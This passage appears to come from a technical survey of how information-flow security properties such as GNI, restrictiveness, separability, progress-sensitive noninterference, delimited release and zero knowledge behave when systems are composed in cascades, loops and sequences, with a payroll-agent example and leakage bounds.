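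5. The low user enters "cancel", and Front passes it to Back. At that moment, either Front or Back has an unanswered message and can't report "nothing to cancel".

If no high message came in, both components may report. A low user who sees both reports therefore knows that no high message arrived before the cancellation, so the connected system violates GNI.

The argument that worked for each component alone never finishes when the two are connected, because each correction requires another. To make Front's report legal after inserting a message, one adds a response from Front. That response is a new message for Back, which has to answer it, and Back's answer is a new message for Front. McLean observes that for any length of time, one can find runs of Front and Back that fit together up to that point, but no pair fits together for the whole run. McLean identifies this feedback as the cause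 of the failure.

Every run of the loop combines a legal run of Front with a legal run of Back, so a guard that checks each component against its own specification would never find a violation. The leak occurs because connecting the components rules out some combinations of runs, including the one in which a high message arrives and both components report "nothing to cancel".

### How much the loop leaks

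GNI covers only what is possible, so McLean added probabilities to measure the leak. Suppose a component with no unanswered message reports "nothing to cancel" half the time. The sender is a Trojan horse, a program that a high user runs but that secretly works for the low user. It can block the high user's messages or send messages of its own.

Slow components would leak even before they were connected. The Trojan horse could flood Front with messages so that some were still waiting when Front sent "cancel", which would lower the chance of a report below one half. McLean therefore assumes that each component is very fast compared with the Trojan horse. Each component on its own then answers every message before the cancellation and reports half the time whatever the Trojan horse does, so its capacity is zero.

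Making the components faster doesn't help, because the message only goes round the loop faster. McLean assumes that nobody controls which component has the message when the cancellation comes. In the figures below, each component is equally likely to have it. The component with the message can't report, and the other still reports half the time.

| Low user sees | No high message | High message |
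|---|---|---|
| neither report | 25% | 50% |
| only Front's report | 25% | 25% |
| only Back's report | 25% | 25% |
| both reports | 25% | 0% |

A channel's capacity is the largest average number of bits it can carry per use. Half of all uses produce a single report. The low user learns nothing from it, because it is just as likely with a high message as without one.

In the other half, the low user sees either both reports or neither. The user always sees neither when there is a high message, and the two results are equally likely when there isn't. This is a Z-channel with crossover probability 1/2, in which one signal always arrives correctly and the other is received as that signal half the time.

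Suppose the Trojan horse sends no message in a fraction q of uses. The Z-channel then carries h(q/2) − q bits on average, where h(x) = −x·log2(x) − (1 − x)·log2(1 − x). This is largest at q = 2/5, where it equals log2(5/4), or about 0.32 bits. Since only half of all uses carry anything, the capacity of the whole channel is

½ · log2(5/4) ≈ 0.16 bits per use

McLean gives a slightly higher figure, about 0.17. At 0.16 bits per use, sending one bit reliably takes about six cancellations on average. Even a low user who sees only Front's reports learns something, because Front reports 50% of the time without a high message and 25% with one. This channel has a capacity of about 0.05 bits per use.

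The zero in the table also depends on the assumption that messages between Front and Back arrive instantly. If they took time to travel, the message could be in transit when the cancellation came, and both components could report. McLean notes that McCullough needs the same assumption to show that the loop violates GNI.

### Restrictiveness

To fix this, McCullough proposed a stronger requirement on each component, called restrictiveness. McCullough noticed that system B may behave differently if a high message arrives immediately before "stop". B can restore the count by sending a high message of its own, but "stop" comes from outside, and B can't delay it long enough to do so. Under restrictiveness, a component's low user must not be able to tell whether a high input arrived immediately before a low input.

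The formal definition uses states. Write s –β→ s′ if the system can go from state s to state s′ while the events in the sequence β occur. Write s ≈ t if two states differ only in high information, and β ≈ γ if two sequences contain the same low events in the same order. A system is restrictive if it meets three conditions:

1. It accepts every input in every state.
2. If s ≈ t, s –β→ s′, and β and γ are sequences of inputs with β ≈ γ, then t –γ→ t′ for some t′ ≈ s′.
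3. If s ≈ t and s –β→ s′, where β is a sequence of outputs, then t –γ→ t′ for some sequence of outputs γ ≈ β and some t′ ≈ s′.

These conditions resemble those of the unwinding theorem. If β contains only high inputs and γ is empty, condition 2 requires that the high inputs not change how the state looks to the low user, which is also what local respect requires. For the deterministic machines that Goguen and Meseguer studied, restrictiveness and noninterference are the same property.

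Back satisfies GNI but isn't restrictive. When it has no unanswered messages, it can receive "cancel" alone or a high message followed immediately by "cancel". The two input sequences contain the same low events, so by condition 2 they must be able to lead to states that look the same. After "cancel" alone, Back can report "nothing to cancel", so by condition 3 it must be able to do so after the other sequence. It can't, because it still had a message to answer when "cancel" arrived. Back satisfies GNI because GNI, unlike restrictiveness, allows a run in which Back answers the message before "cancel" arrives.

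The equivalent test for the payroll agent would be to give it a confidential message and the clerk's request, one straight after the other. To pass, the agent would have to be able to send exactly the same emails as it could without the confidential message.

### The hookup theorem

McCullough developed the theory in papers from 1987 onwards. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) states that connecting restrictive systems, even in a loop, produces a restrictive system. In their proof, Brackin and colleagues take two restrictive machines, M and N, and treat a pair of states, one from each machine, as one state of the combined machine. Two pairs look the same to the low user if their M states look the same and their N states look the same.

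Inputs from outside are easy to deal with. Each machine receives its share of them and satisfies condition 2, so the pair does too. The combined machine accepts every input because M and N do.

The harder case is an output, because it may also be an input to the other machine. Suppose M sends an output e in one run, and consider a second run whose state looks the same to the low user. By condition 3, M can send outputs in the second run that contain the same low events as e, and end in a state that looks the same as its state after e. Some of these outputs may go to N. Their high messages may differ from those N received in the first run, but their low events are the same, so by condition 2 N can accept them and reach a state that looks the same as its state in the first run. The two pairs of states therefore still match, which proves condition 3 for M's outputs. The same argument with M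 and N exchanged proves it for N's outputs.

This step fails for Front and Back because Back could repair the effect of an extra message only by sending a response, which then affected Front. A restrictive N needs no such response, so nothing returns to M and the argument ends there.

The theorem also covers programs that nobody has verified. A program that receives only information at or below its own level, and sends only to its own level or above, is automatically restrictive. A system built from such programs and verified restrictive components is therefore restrictive, even if some of the unverified programs are Trojan horses.

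The guarantee is still possibilistic. Suppose a component receives secret bits and, after each one, publishes a bit that has a 99% chance of matching it and a 1% chance of being its reverse. Either public value is always possible, so the component can meet all three conditions. Yet this channel carries more than 0.9 bits per use, several times as much as McCullough's loop.

Condition 1 also matters, because a component can leak information by refusing inputs. UC Davis gives an example with two low programs, Louie and Dewey, and a high program, Hughie. Each satisfies the 1982 definition on its own, since Louie and Dewey take no input and Hughie produces no output. Louie and Dewey send messages to Hughie through separate one-message buffers, and a sender has to wait while its buffer is full. Louie sends two messages and then publishes a 0, and Dewey does the same but publishes a 1.

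Louie and Dewey both get stuck on their second message. Hughie then reads a secret bit and takes a message from Louie's buffer if the bit is 0, or from Dewey's if it is 1. This frees one of them to continue, and the public output is the secret bit. Hughie leaks the bit by making room in a buffer, without sending anything to a low program.

Programs that wait for replies are common but were awkward to describe as restrictive machines. Brackin and colleagues explain that if a task read a file, the developer had to split the task into one part that ended with the request for the file and another that began when the file arrived. Their report therefore includes a version of restrictiveness for clients that wait for replies from servers, with its own composition theorem. Clients and servers have to meet different conditions in this version, so the developer needs to know which role each component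 will play before proving anything about it.

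## 1990–2014: which connections preserve which security property

Some versions of noninterference hold under every connection, so McCullough's loop does not show that noninterference in general fails to compose. The loop breaks GNI, but GNI still holds under every connection without feedback and under many with feedback.

By the early 1990s, researchers knew they could safely connect restrictive components to one another. But McLean noted that nobody could say what would happen if a component with one security property fed a component with a different one.

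Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport had already developed a general theory of composition, but it covers only requirements that each trace meets or violates by itself. McLean needed one for requirements on whole sets of traces.

### Combining two runs into a third

The theory starts from a requirement that the possibilistic properties share: if a system allows two runs, it must also allow a third that combines parts of both. The properties differ in which parts the combined run must keep.

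The simplest case is separability, which McLean introduced. The combined run takes everything that high users enter and receive from run 1, and everything that low users enter and receive from run 2. Let σ|H be the high inputs and outputs in trace σ, and σ|L the low ones. A system with the set of traces Σ satisfies separability if

∀σ1, σ2 ∈ Σ ∃σ ∈ Σ (σ|H = σ1|H ∧ σ|L = σ2|L)

Such a system behaves like two unconnected machines, one for high users and one for low users.

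GNI is weaker than separability. The combined run must keep the high inputs of run 1 and the low inputs and outputs of run 2, but its high outputs may be anything. The four-trace system described earlier shows the difference. Its high output is 1 if the high and low inputs differ and 0 if they agree. In one of its runs, every input and output is 0. In another, both inputs are 1, so the high output is 0, and the low output is 1. Separability requires a run that combines the high side of the first with the low side of the second, with a high input and output of 0 and a low input and output of 1. The system has no such run, because its high output is 1 whenever the inputs differ. It does have a run with the same inputs and low output but a high output of 1, which meets GNI's requirement for this pair.

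McLean describes separability and GNI with selective interleaving functions, which are rules for building one trace from two. Each function labels every input and output channel 1, 2 or 0. A channel labelled 1 copies the first trace, a channel labelled 2 copies the second, and a channel labelled 0 may carry anything. For separability, high channels are labelled 1 and low channels 2. GNI uses the same labels, except that high outputs are labelled 0. A system satisfies a property if some function with that property's labels turns every pair of the system's traces into a trace of the same system.

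Two more properties fit this scheme if run 1 is always a run in which nothing happens. Noninference, which Colin O'Halloran proposed in 1990, requires that deleting every high input and output from a run leaves a run that the system allows. Generalized noninference requires only that the high inputs disappear, and the high outputs may change. In all four properties, the combined run keeps the low inputs and outputs of run 2.

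| Property | High inputs of the combined run | High outputs of the combined run |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | those of run 1 | those of run 1 |
| GNI | those of run 1 | anything |
| Noninference | none | none |
| Generalized noninference | none | anything |

Separability is the strongest of the four properties and generalized noninference the weakest, at least for systems whose possible behaviors include doing nothing. GNI and noninference lie in between, and neither implies the other.

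Suppose the payroll agent writes each of the clerk's requests to a confidential log before answering it. This agent satisfies GNI but not noninference, because deleting the log entries leaves a run in which the agent answered an unlogged request, which it never does. The earlier agent that says "clear" only if no confidential message has arrived fails GNI but satisfies noninference, because deleting confidential messages never makes an answer impossible.

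Noninference therefore rejects a harmless log and accepts a leak. McLean criticized it for both, and thought separability was close to ideal for nondeterministic systems. But separability rejects the log too, because it doesn't let low events affect high outputs. High users may read the low channels directly, but the system can't use a high channel to send them a record of low activity. The payroll agent would fail separability by writing a confidential summary when the clerk asks for one.

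### Product, cascade and feedback

McLean studied three ways to connect two components. A product places them side by side, with no messages between them. In a cascade, the outputs of a sender become the inputs of a receiver, and nothing comes back. In feedback, the receiver's outputs also return to the sender. A designer can build any connection between two components from products, feedback and a dummy component that passes its input on unchanged.

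The table gives the results when both components have the same property.

| Property | Product | Cascade | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | preserved | preserved | preserved |
| Noninference | preserved | preserved | preserved |
| GNI | preserved | preserved | not in general |
| Generalized noninference | preserved | not in general | not in general |

McLean's 1994 paper listed generalized noninference as safe in a cascade. Zakinthinos and Lee, in *A General Theory of Security Properties* (1997), attribute this mistake to an unstated assumption about which traces the rules apply to. They credit McLean with correcting it in *A general theory of composition for a class of “possibilistic” properties* (1996).

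A cascade that fails is easy to construct. Suppose the payroll agent passes the mail agent the clerk's request and a confidential note, marked "urgent" if a confidential message has arrived and "routine" if none has. The mail agent tells the accountant "later" if the note is urgent and "now" if it is routine. Without a note, the mail agent may say either.

Each agent satisfies generalized noninference on its own. If no confidential message had arrived, the payroll agent could have forwarded the same request with a routine note. If there had been no note, the mail agent could have given the same answer. But the payroll agent always sends a note, so the case without a note, which the mail agent's guarantee depends on, never occurs in the connected system. The answer "later" therefore reveals that a confidential message has arrived.

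McLean also studied cascades of components with different properties. Connecting a separable component to a GNI component gives a system that satisfies GNI. Connecting a separable component to a noninference component gives a system that satisfies noninference, as long as the connected system is able to do nothing. In both cases the system has the weaker of the two properties, so a designer can mix components without finding one property that suits them all.

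### Why GNI survives a cascade but not a loop

McLean illustrates the cascade with arithmetic. The sender adds its high and low inputs to get its high output, and the receiver multiplies its high and low inputs to get its own. Both copy their low input to their low output. If the high user enters 3 and the low user enters 2, the sender passes on a high 5 and a low 2, and the receiver outputs a high 10 and a low 2.

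To check GNI, we can change the high input to 4. The sender now passes on 6 and the receiver's high output becomes 12, but the low output is still 2. The change passes through the cascade and appears only in an output that the low user can't see. This works because GNI requires that the receiver can still produce the same low output whatever its high input, and nothing the receiver does can affect the sender.

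With feedback, the receiver's new output becomes a new input for the sender. A combined run is then possible only if the receiver accepts what the sender sends and the sender accepts what comes back. The second condition rules out runs that a cascade would have allowed. GNI requires a particular combined run to exist, so it fails if that run is ruled out, as happened with Front and Back.

Separability and noninference avoid this problem because they fix the events on every channel. Suppose a connected system has separable components, and in each component we combine the high side of run 1 with the low side of run 2. High messages between the components now come from run 1 at both ends, and low messages from run 2 at both ends, so the ends still match as they did in the original runs. Under GNI, each component's high outputs can change to make its combined run legal, and the changes in the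 two components may not be compatible.

Some feedback loops still preserve GNI. In McLean's example, a component copies its low input to its low output and sends random high outputs. Two copies can feed each other safely, because either could have produced any high message by chance. But a designer has to examine what the components do to know this, because knowing that both satisfy GNI isn't enough. McLean recommended avoiding feedback wherever possible.

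The same explanation applies when a designer merges two sets of behaviours into one system. Suppose one agent handles only payroll files that list redundancies, and always proposes Thursday to the accountant. Another handles only files without redundancies, and always proposes Tuesday. Neither agent leaks, because its email never varies. If the office uses whichever agent fits the month's file, it has recreated the leaking agent from the start. Merging the two sets brings together pairs of runs that were never in the same system before, and each new pair needs a combined run that neither agent supplies. (Removing runs from a single system can also break these properties, as when a programmer settles a choice that the specification left open.)

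### When a loop is safe

Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes when there is no feedback. In *How and why feedback composition fails*, Zakinthinos and Lee (1996) proved that feedback between two components is the only kind of connection between GNI components that can break GNI.

Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, reports two conditions from this work under which loops are safe:

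- every loop that carries high messages contains a delay component, which holds each returning message until after the next low event; or
- every loop contains at least three components, in which case the length of any delay doesn't matter.

The Front and Back example shows how a delay component helps. Suppose the delay component holds Back's answers on their way to Front. A high message arrives, Front answers it, and Back answers Front. The delay component keeps Back's answer until after the next low event, so Front and Back have time to finish before that event. Neither need have an unanswered message when the cancellation comes, and both can report "nothing to cancel", just as they could without the high message.

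A simpler way is to add a third component, a relay that carries messages from Back to Front. The high message may be in the relay when the cancellation comes, and both components can then report.

GNI therefore composes in any network without feedback, and in a network with feedback if its loops meet one of these conditions. In a direct loop between two components, whether GNI is preserved depends on the components. For deterministic machines that accept every input, the original 1982 definition is equivalent to restrictiveness, so by McCullough's hookup theorem it is preserved in loops of any kind.

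The conditions for GNI are stricter than they may look, because even a question and its answer form a direct loop. If the payroll agent asks the mail agent whether a confidential message has gone out, and the mail agent replies, the designer needs a delay component or a stronger property.

The conditions also do not account for probabilities. Suppose the high message is equally likely to be in Front, in Back or in the relay when the cancellation comes, and that a component with nothing to answer reports half the time. Both components then report in about 8% of uses with a high message, compared with 25% without one. The relay restores GNI because it allows both components to report even when there is a high message, but a low user who sees many cancellations can still learn a good deal from how often both report.

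### Stronger properties that compose everywhere

Separability composes in every network but rejects harmless systems. Zakinthinos and Lee looked for a less restrictive property that still prevents all possibilistic flow from high to low. Their framework groups all the runs that look the same to the low user, and defines a security property as a condition on which runs every such group must contain.

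The perfect security property has two requirements. First, deleting all the high events from a run must leave a run that the system allows. Second, if only low events follow some point in a run, and the system could perform a high event at that point, it must be able to perform that event and then continue with the same low events.

The second requirement applies only to high events that are possible at that point, given all events so far, including low ones. Low activity may therefore influence high outputs. The payroll agent can keep a confidential log and still satisfy the property, provided it may write each entry at any time after the request. Zakinthinos and Lee proved that the property composes and that any weaker one lets the low user rule out some high event. They also found that most properties in the literature are weaker than this one.

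Restrictiveness protects high inputs and composes, but if those inputs are the only secrets, a weaker property may be enough. In 1988, Dale Johnson and Javier Thayer proposed such a property, forward correctability, which also composes. Roughly, if someone inserts or deletes a high input immediately before a low input, the system must be able to compensate afterwards without altering anything the low user sees.

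Mantel showed that the test for deletions immediately before a low input is unnecessary, and that a narrower test for insertions is enough. This contradicts Zakinthinos and Lee, who had described forward correctability as the weakest composable property of its kind. The result is also useful in practice because a weaker requirement is easier to prove for each component.

### Mantel's account of the results

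By 2002, many theorems about composition had been proved by different methods. Mantel derived most of them from a single lemma. Its proof merges the runs of two components event by event from the beginning, like closing a zipper. Where the runs differ on a message, one of them must be corrected. Whether the merge can be completed depends on where the effects of that correction go.

In some systems, a correction in one component never affects the other. This is always true of a product, because the components exchange no messages. It is also true in any network for separability, noninference and the perfect security property, because these properties leave no high message to correct.

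In a cascade of GNI components, corrections affect only the receiver, so the zipper closes as long as the receiver can accept extra high inputs without changing what the low user sees. The cascade with the urgent and routine notes can therefore be repaired by making the mail agent satisfy GNI. The agent would then have to be able to give either answer whatever the note said, so "later" would reveal nothing.

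In a loop, corrections can go both ways, so each component must be able to absorb an extra high input that arrives just before a low one. Forward correctability and its weaker variant guarantee this ability. Back lacks it, as McCullough's example showed.

The lemma also extends to networks of many components. Mantel proved that a network preserves the same protection for high inputs if, in every pair of components, at least one can make its corrections without affecting the other. This holds even if some groups of components within the network affect one another in both directions. The rule about loops of three or more components is a special case.

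Guttman and Rowe's result depends instead on the layout of the network. They model a system as a graph of locations joined by one-way channels. A cut set is a set of channels that separates a source of information from a possible recipient. If the messages on the cut set disclose nothing about the source, the recipient can learn nothing about it. A similar result holds for limited disclosures. In the payroll office, if information from the payroll file can reach outsiders only through a few channels into the mail system, the company can concentrate on what those channels disclose.

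### When a program may fall silent

Tools that check programs for leaks usually enforce a different condition from GNI. In *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* (2014), Rafnsson and Sabelfeld found that the condition enforced by Jif, FlowCaml, JSFlow, the SPARK Examiner and other tools can fail to compose even without feedback.

The condition is progress-insensitive noninterference, which stops secrets from changing the values of public outputs but lets them affect whether the next public output ever appears. This makes loops much easier to handle because the tool doesn't have to prove that a loop involving a secret will end. Two sequences of public outputs count as compatible if they are the same or one is the beginning of the other.

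In Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's example, program A reads a secret number. Everyone can see that the number has arrived, but not its value. A publishes 0 if the number is even and nothing if it is odd. Program B reads no secrets and publishes 1.

| Secret number | A alone | B alone | A and B under a fair scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | 1 | 0, 1 or 1, 0 |
| odd | nothing | 1 | 1 |

Program A satisfies the condition by itself, because an empty output counts as the beginning of the output 0. A fair scheduler eventually gives every program a turn, so B always publishes its 1. Together, the two programs can publish 0 and then 1 if the number is even, but only 1 if it is odd. Neither sequence is the beginning of the other, so the combined system violates the condition.

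An unfair scheduler would hide the problem. It could keep B waiting forever whenever the number was odd, so the system would publish nothing, which is compatible with any output. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld proved that the condition composes if the scheduler may starve programs in this way, even when the programs exchange messages in both directions. They concluded that the condition is a poor basis for reasoning about programs that run independently, since such programs should always get their turn.

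Their main remedy is progress-sensitive noninterference, which also forbids secrets from affecting whether public outputs appear. Program A fails this stronger condition. Programs that satisfy it compose side by side, in cascades and with feedback, whether or not the scheduler is fair. All the programs have to satisfy it, since combining A with Program B, which does satisfy it, still produces a leak.

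The proof assumes that each program can accept any input at any time and can always take a step of its own. Designers can arrange this by queuing messages until the receiving program is ready. Feedback preserves the stronger condition for much the same reason that it preserves restrictiveness. Whenever a secret input arrives, the program must still be able to produce the remaining public outputs, even if a public input follows immediately.

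Sending a program's output straight back to the same program still causes a problem. Suppose that after receiving a secret message, a program has to send a secret message before it can publish a 0. If its message returns at once as a new secret input, it has to send another, and it never publishes the 0. A buffer solves the problem by holding the returning message so that the program can publish the 0 first.

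If a component can't meet the stronger condition, the designer can give it security levels that no other component uses. Program A's silence would then no longer affect any other program's outputs at those levels. This rules out many useful combinations, including any in which A and B publish to the same audience.

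## 1990–2017: secure steps performed one after another

When one program finishes before the next starts, the second can't affect the first, so the loops that break GNI can't occur. In the simplest case, a sequence of secure programs is therefore secure.

### A sequence that is safe

*A Model for Delimited Information Release* (Sabelfeld and Myers, 2003) defines noninterference for programs that start with some values in memory, compute and stop. Every variable is high or low, and two memories look the same to the low observer if their low variables have the same values. A program satisfies noninterference if two runs that start from memories that look the same never end in memories that look different.

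Let C1 and C2 be deterministic programs that satisfy this definition and always finish. Suppose we run C1 and then C2 from each of two memories that look the same.

1. After C1, the two memories still look the same, because C1 satisfies noninterference.
2. C2 therefore starts from two memories that look the same. They still look the same after C2, because C2 satisfies noninterference.

So the sequence satisfies noninterference, and the same argument applies to longer sequences. C1 can safely leave secrets in the high variables for C2 to use, because C2's guarantee covers every pair of starting memories with the same low variables, however much their high variables differ.

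The proof assumes that both programs finish, that the low observer sees only the final memory, and that neither program is meant to release a secret. Many useful programs break at least one of these assumptions.

### Secrets that affect whether a program finishes

Suppose the payroll agent runs a program that checks the payroll file and loops forever if the file lists redundancies. When that program finishes, the agent runs a second one, which posts "payroll closed" on a public page. The first program never writes to a low variable, and the second never reads a high one, but the notice appears only if the file lists no redundancies.

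Sabelfeld and Myers' definition misses this leak because it compares only runs that finish. Both programs satisfy the definition, and so does the sequence. To catch the leak, a definition has to consider which public events can still happen. Adding the second program makes the end of the first visible outside the company. Nobody there can see it when the first program runs alone, so it may seem reasonable for a definition to treat it as invisible.

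Noce (2025), in *Conservation of CSP Noninterference Security under Sequential Composition*, gives a computer-checked theorem that deals with this problem. CSP is a language that describes processes by the events they can perform, and it treats successful termination as an event of its own. The process P; Q behaves like P until P terminates successfully, and then like Q. Noce proved that if P and Q are secure, P; Q is secure too, given a technical condition on the events that P can refuse and two more important assumptions:

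- An event may affect termination only if the policy also allows it to affect every other event.
- Whenever P can terminate, it can't do anything else instead.

Noce shows that the theorem fails without the first assumption. Let P perform an event a and then terminate, and let Q perform an event b. The policy allows a to affect termination but not to affect b. Each process is secure by itself, because P never performs b and Q never performs a. But P; Q can perform b only after a, so a affects b. In the payroll office, a would be the successful check of the file and b the public notice.

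The second assumption is also necessary. Suppose P can either answer a public enquiry or terminate, and Q handles a confidential message. Then P; Q can begin by answering the enquiry or by handling the message. If it handles the message first, P has terminated and can no longer answer the enquiry. The confidential event has therefore affected a public one, which neither process could cause by itself.

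The theorem extends to any list of processes, and the last process doesn't have to meet the second assumption. It also covers policies with permitted routes, such as the one for the encryption controller. The payroll agent can meet the first assumption by starting the public program at a fixed time and abandoning the check of the payroll file if the check is still running then.

### Programs that publish results as they run

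Developers have often defended definitions that ignore unfinished runs by arguing that the leak is small. A program either finishes or it doesn't, so a single run reveals at most one bit. Askarov, Hunt and colleagues (2008), in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit*, showed that this argument fails when a program publishes results along the way. Their main example counts upwards:

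    for i = 0 to max
        output i
        if i = secret then loop forever

An observer sees the numbers from 0 up to the secret, then no more output. Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner still accept programs of this kind. They allow the output because the number of rounds doesn't depend on the secret, and they allow the test in the third line because it doesn't publish anything or change a variable. Each round reveals only whether the program continues, but together the rounds reveal the whole secret.

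These tools enforce the progress-insensitive condition that Rafnsson and Sabelfeld studied for programs running side by side. This condition allows a secret to affect whether the next output appears, but not what that output is. Askarov and colleagues worked out how much a program can leak under it.

For a given public input, every possible sequence of outputs is the beginning of the same longest sequence. An observer who waits for up to t outputs can therefore see only t + 1 different outcomes: silence after 0, 1, 2, … or t − 1 outputs, or all t outputs. An N-bit secret has 2^N possible values, so the observer needs at least 2^N outcomes to identify every value with certainty, which means t must be at least 2^N − 1. By contrast, a program that could print the secret's bits one by one would need only N outputs.

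The observer might settle for a guess. If all values are equally likely, a blind guess is right with probability 1/2^N. After watching the program, the observer makes one best guess for each of the t + 1 outcomes, so the probability of being right is at most

(t + 1)/2^N

Watching therefore adds at most t/2^N. For a random 128-bit key, a billion outputs add about 3 × 10⁻³⁰.

Shorter secrets get much less protection. In an experiment with FlowCaml, a 32-bit number leaked in under six seconds on a 3 GHz processor. Askarov and colleagues estimated that a credit card number with 15 significant digits would take about eighteen and a half days to leak at that rate. Leaking a salary with 10,000 possible values takes at most 10,000 outputs, and a single output is enough to reveal whether the payroll file lists redundancies.

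The bound also covers only one run. For example, a program might read a public number k, get stuck if the kth bit of a secret key is 1, and otherwise output 0. This program satisfies the condition, but each run reveals one bit of the key. An observer who can restart it with a different k each time learns a 128-bit key in 128 runs.

Replacing the endless loop with a crash doesn't help, since the output stops in either case. Progress-sensitive noninterference, the stronger condition described earlier, prevents the leak, but developers must then either prove that every loop involving a secret ends or avoid such loops.

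### Permitted releases that add up

Even programs that always finish can leak if the policy allows them to release something at each step. Suppose the company lets the payroll agent tell a lender whether an employee's salary is above an amount the lender names. Salaries are multiples of 10 up to 100,000, so there are 10,000 possible values. Each yes-or-no answer releases at most one bit. The employee earns 61,230.

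| Lender's question | Answer | Salaries still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50,000? | yes | 5,000 |
| Above 75,000? | no | 2,500 |
| Above 62,500? | no | 1,250 |
| Above 56,250? | yes | 625 |

If the lender keeps halving the range, ten more answers leave only one salary. With n answers, the lender can distinguish at most 2^n values. Fourteen answers are needed to identify every salary, because thirteen can distinguish only 2^13 = 8,192 values, while fourteen can distinguish 2^14 = 16,384.

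A per-action check passes all fourteen answers, since the company permits each of them. A monitor that records every question could stop the lender, but only if someone had set a limit on the number of answers. Comparing runs doesn't solve the problem either, because the lender sees the same thing in every run if the comparison uses only payroll files that give the same permitted answers.

Sabelfeld and Myers describe the same search in an electronic wallet. A shop's program asks whether the wallet holds at least the price of an item and, if it does, takes the payment. The customer accepts that this reveals one bit. An attacker can put the test in a loop and choose the prices so that each answer reveals one binary digit of the balance. (The attack also empties the wallet.)

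A release can also reveal more than intended because of an earlier step that releases nothing. Suppose the policy lets a program publish the average salary. The first step overwrites every salary in memory with one employee's salary. This changes only high variables, so it satisfies noninterference. The second step publishes the average, as the policy allows, but the average is now that employee's exact salary.

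To rule out such attacks, Sabelfeld and Myers proposed a property called delimited release. The policy is the list of expressions that the program declassifies, such as the average salary, and the definition uses their values at the start of the run. If two starting memories look the same and give the same value for every expression on the list, the final memories must look the same too.

If two employees earn 2 and 3 in one file and 3 and 2 in another, the average is 2.5 in both. But if the program overwrites both salaries with the first employee's before averaging them, it publishes 2 for one file and 3 for the other, so it fails the test. The wallet attack also fails the test, because it reveals more than the one comparison on the list, with the starting price.

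Sabelfeld and Myers also give rules for checking a program automatically. To approve "C1, then C2", the checker must approve both parts and confirm that C1 doesn't change any variable that C2 uses in a release. This rule is stricter than the definition. For example, it rejects a program that replaces a secret number with its parity (whether it is odd or even) and then releases the result, even though this reveals less than releasing the number itself.

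Delimited release prevents a program from revealing more than its list allows, but it doesn't limit how much the listed items reveal together. If a program contains fourteen different questions about a salary, the definition permits all fourteen answers. Sabelfeld and Myers note that it can't express a policy such as "either of these two secrets, but not both". The definition also applies to one run at a time, so if a lender asks each question in a new run, every run satisfies it.

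### An observer who remembers earlier steps

In the salary example, every answer tells the lender something. An observer can also learn something from one step that becomes useful only in the next. Cryptographers encountered this problem in zero-knowledge proofs, in which a prover convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

The original definition of zero knowledge, by Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, uses a simulator, which is an efficient program with no access to the prover. (Efficient means that the running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the input.) For every efficient verifier, including one that cheats, there must be a simulator whose conversations no efficient test can distinguish from real ones. The verifier then gains nothing from the prover, because it could have run the simulator instead.

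Goldreich and Krawczyk, in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, proved that a protocol can satisfy this definition when it runs once and fail it when it runs twice in a row. Their protocol uses a yes-or-no function K that no efficient program can compute. For inputs of length n, it also uses a set S of strings, each 4n bits long. No efficient program can find a member of S, except with negligible probability, and no efficient test can distinguish a random member of S from a random string. Given an input x, the protocol works as follows:

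1. The verifier sends the prover a random string.
2. If the string is in S, the prover replies with K(x).
3. If the string is not in S, the prover replies with a random member of S.

In a single run, the verifier has almost no chance of sending a member of S. It therefore receives a string it can't distinguish from a random one, and a simulator can imitate the prover by sending a random string.

In a second run, a cheating verifier sends back the string it received in the first. This string is in S, so the prover replies with K(x). No simulator can imitate that conversation, because it would have to compute K.

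The proof for C1 and C2 worked because C2's guarantee covered whatever C1 left in memory. The original definition of zero knowledge doesn't cover what the verifier keeps from an earlier run. It protects against a verifier that starts with only x, but the verifier starts the second run with a member of S as well.

The repair is to require the guarantee for every verifier that starts with some additional string, called an auxiliary input, which the simulator also receives. A record of the first run can then serve as the auxiliary input to the second, so the second guarantee covers a verifier that remembers the first run. Goldreich and Oren (1994) proved that zero knowledge with auxiliary input holds for any sequence of such proofs. Goldreich and Krawczyk's protocol fails this stronger definition in a single run, because a verifier that receives a member of S as its auxiliary input can obtain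 K(x) immediately. This assumes that K remains hard to compute for someone who has a member of S.

The counterexample depends on a very powerful prover, since no efficient program can recognize members of S. *Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proofs with Efficient Provers* (Birrell and Vadhan, 2009) showed that if the prover is efficient, a proof that meets the original definition still meets it after any fixed number of repetitions. The result requires the tests that compare real and simulated conversations to have at least as much information as the prover. If the tests have only the verifier's input, two repetitions can break the property, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty. Birrell and Vadhan left open what happens when the number of repetitions grows with the length of the input.

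Auxiliary input doesn't make it safe to run proofs at the same time. Goldreich and Krawczyk give two protocols that use a large collection of sets like S. In the first, the prover picks a set at random and reveals K(x) to anyone who can produce a member of it. In the second, the prover supplies a member of any set the verifier names. Running one protocol after the other is safe because the first prover picks a new set each time and the verifier can't predict which. When both run together, the verifier can ask the second prover for a member of the set the first has just picked, and use it to obtain K(x).

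### Counting leakage in bits

Many programs have to release something, so later researchers looked for limits on the total. One approach measures how much an observation improves the observer's chance of guessing the secret in a single try. If V is the chance of a correct guess beforehand and V′ is the average chance afterwards, the leakage in bits is

log2(V′/V)

This measure is called min-entropy leakage. If all 10,000 salaries are equally likely, the lender's first answer raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000. The chance has doubled, so the leakage is one bit.

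The amount leaked depends on what the observer believed beforehand, and its maximum over all possible beliefs is the min-capacity. In *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow*, Kawamoto, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2016) derive a known result that makes leakage budgets possible. If two programs process the same secret and their random choices are independent, the min-capacity of the two together is at most the sum of their separate min-capacities. Fourteen yes-or-no answers can therefore leak at most 14 bits. A salary with 10,000 equally likely values contains about 13.3 bits, so the limit is close to what the lender needs to determine it.

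The bound can also be much too high. Kawamoto and colleagues consider a program that reports a secret bit correctly 90% of the time. Its min-capacity is about 0.85 bits, so the bound for two reports is about 1.70 bits. But a secret bit can't leak more than one bit, and the min-capacity of the two reports together is still about 0.85 bits.

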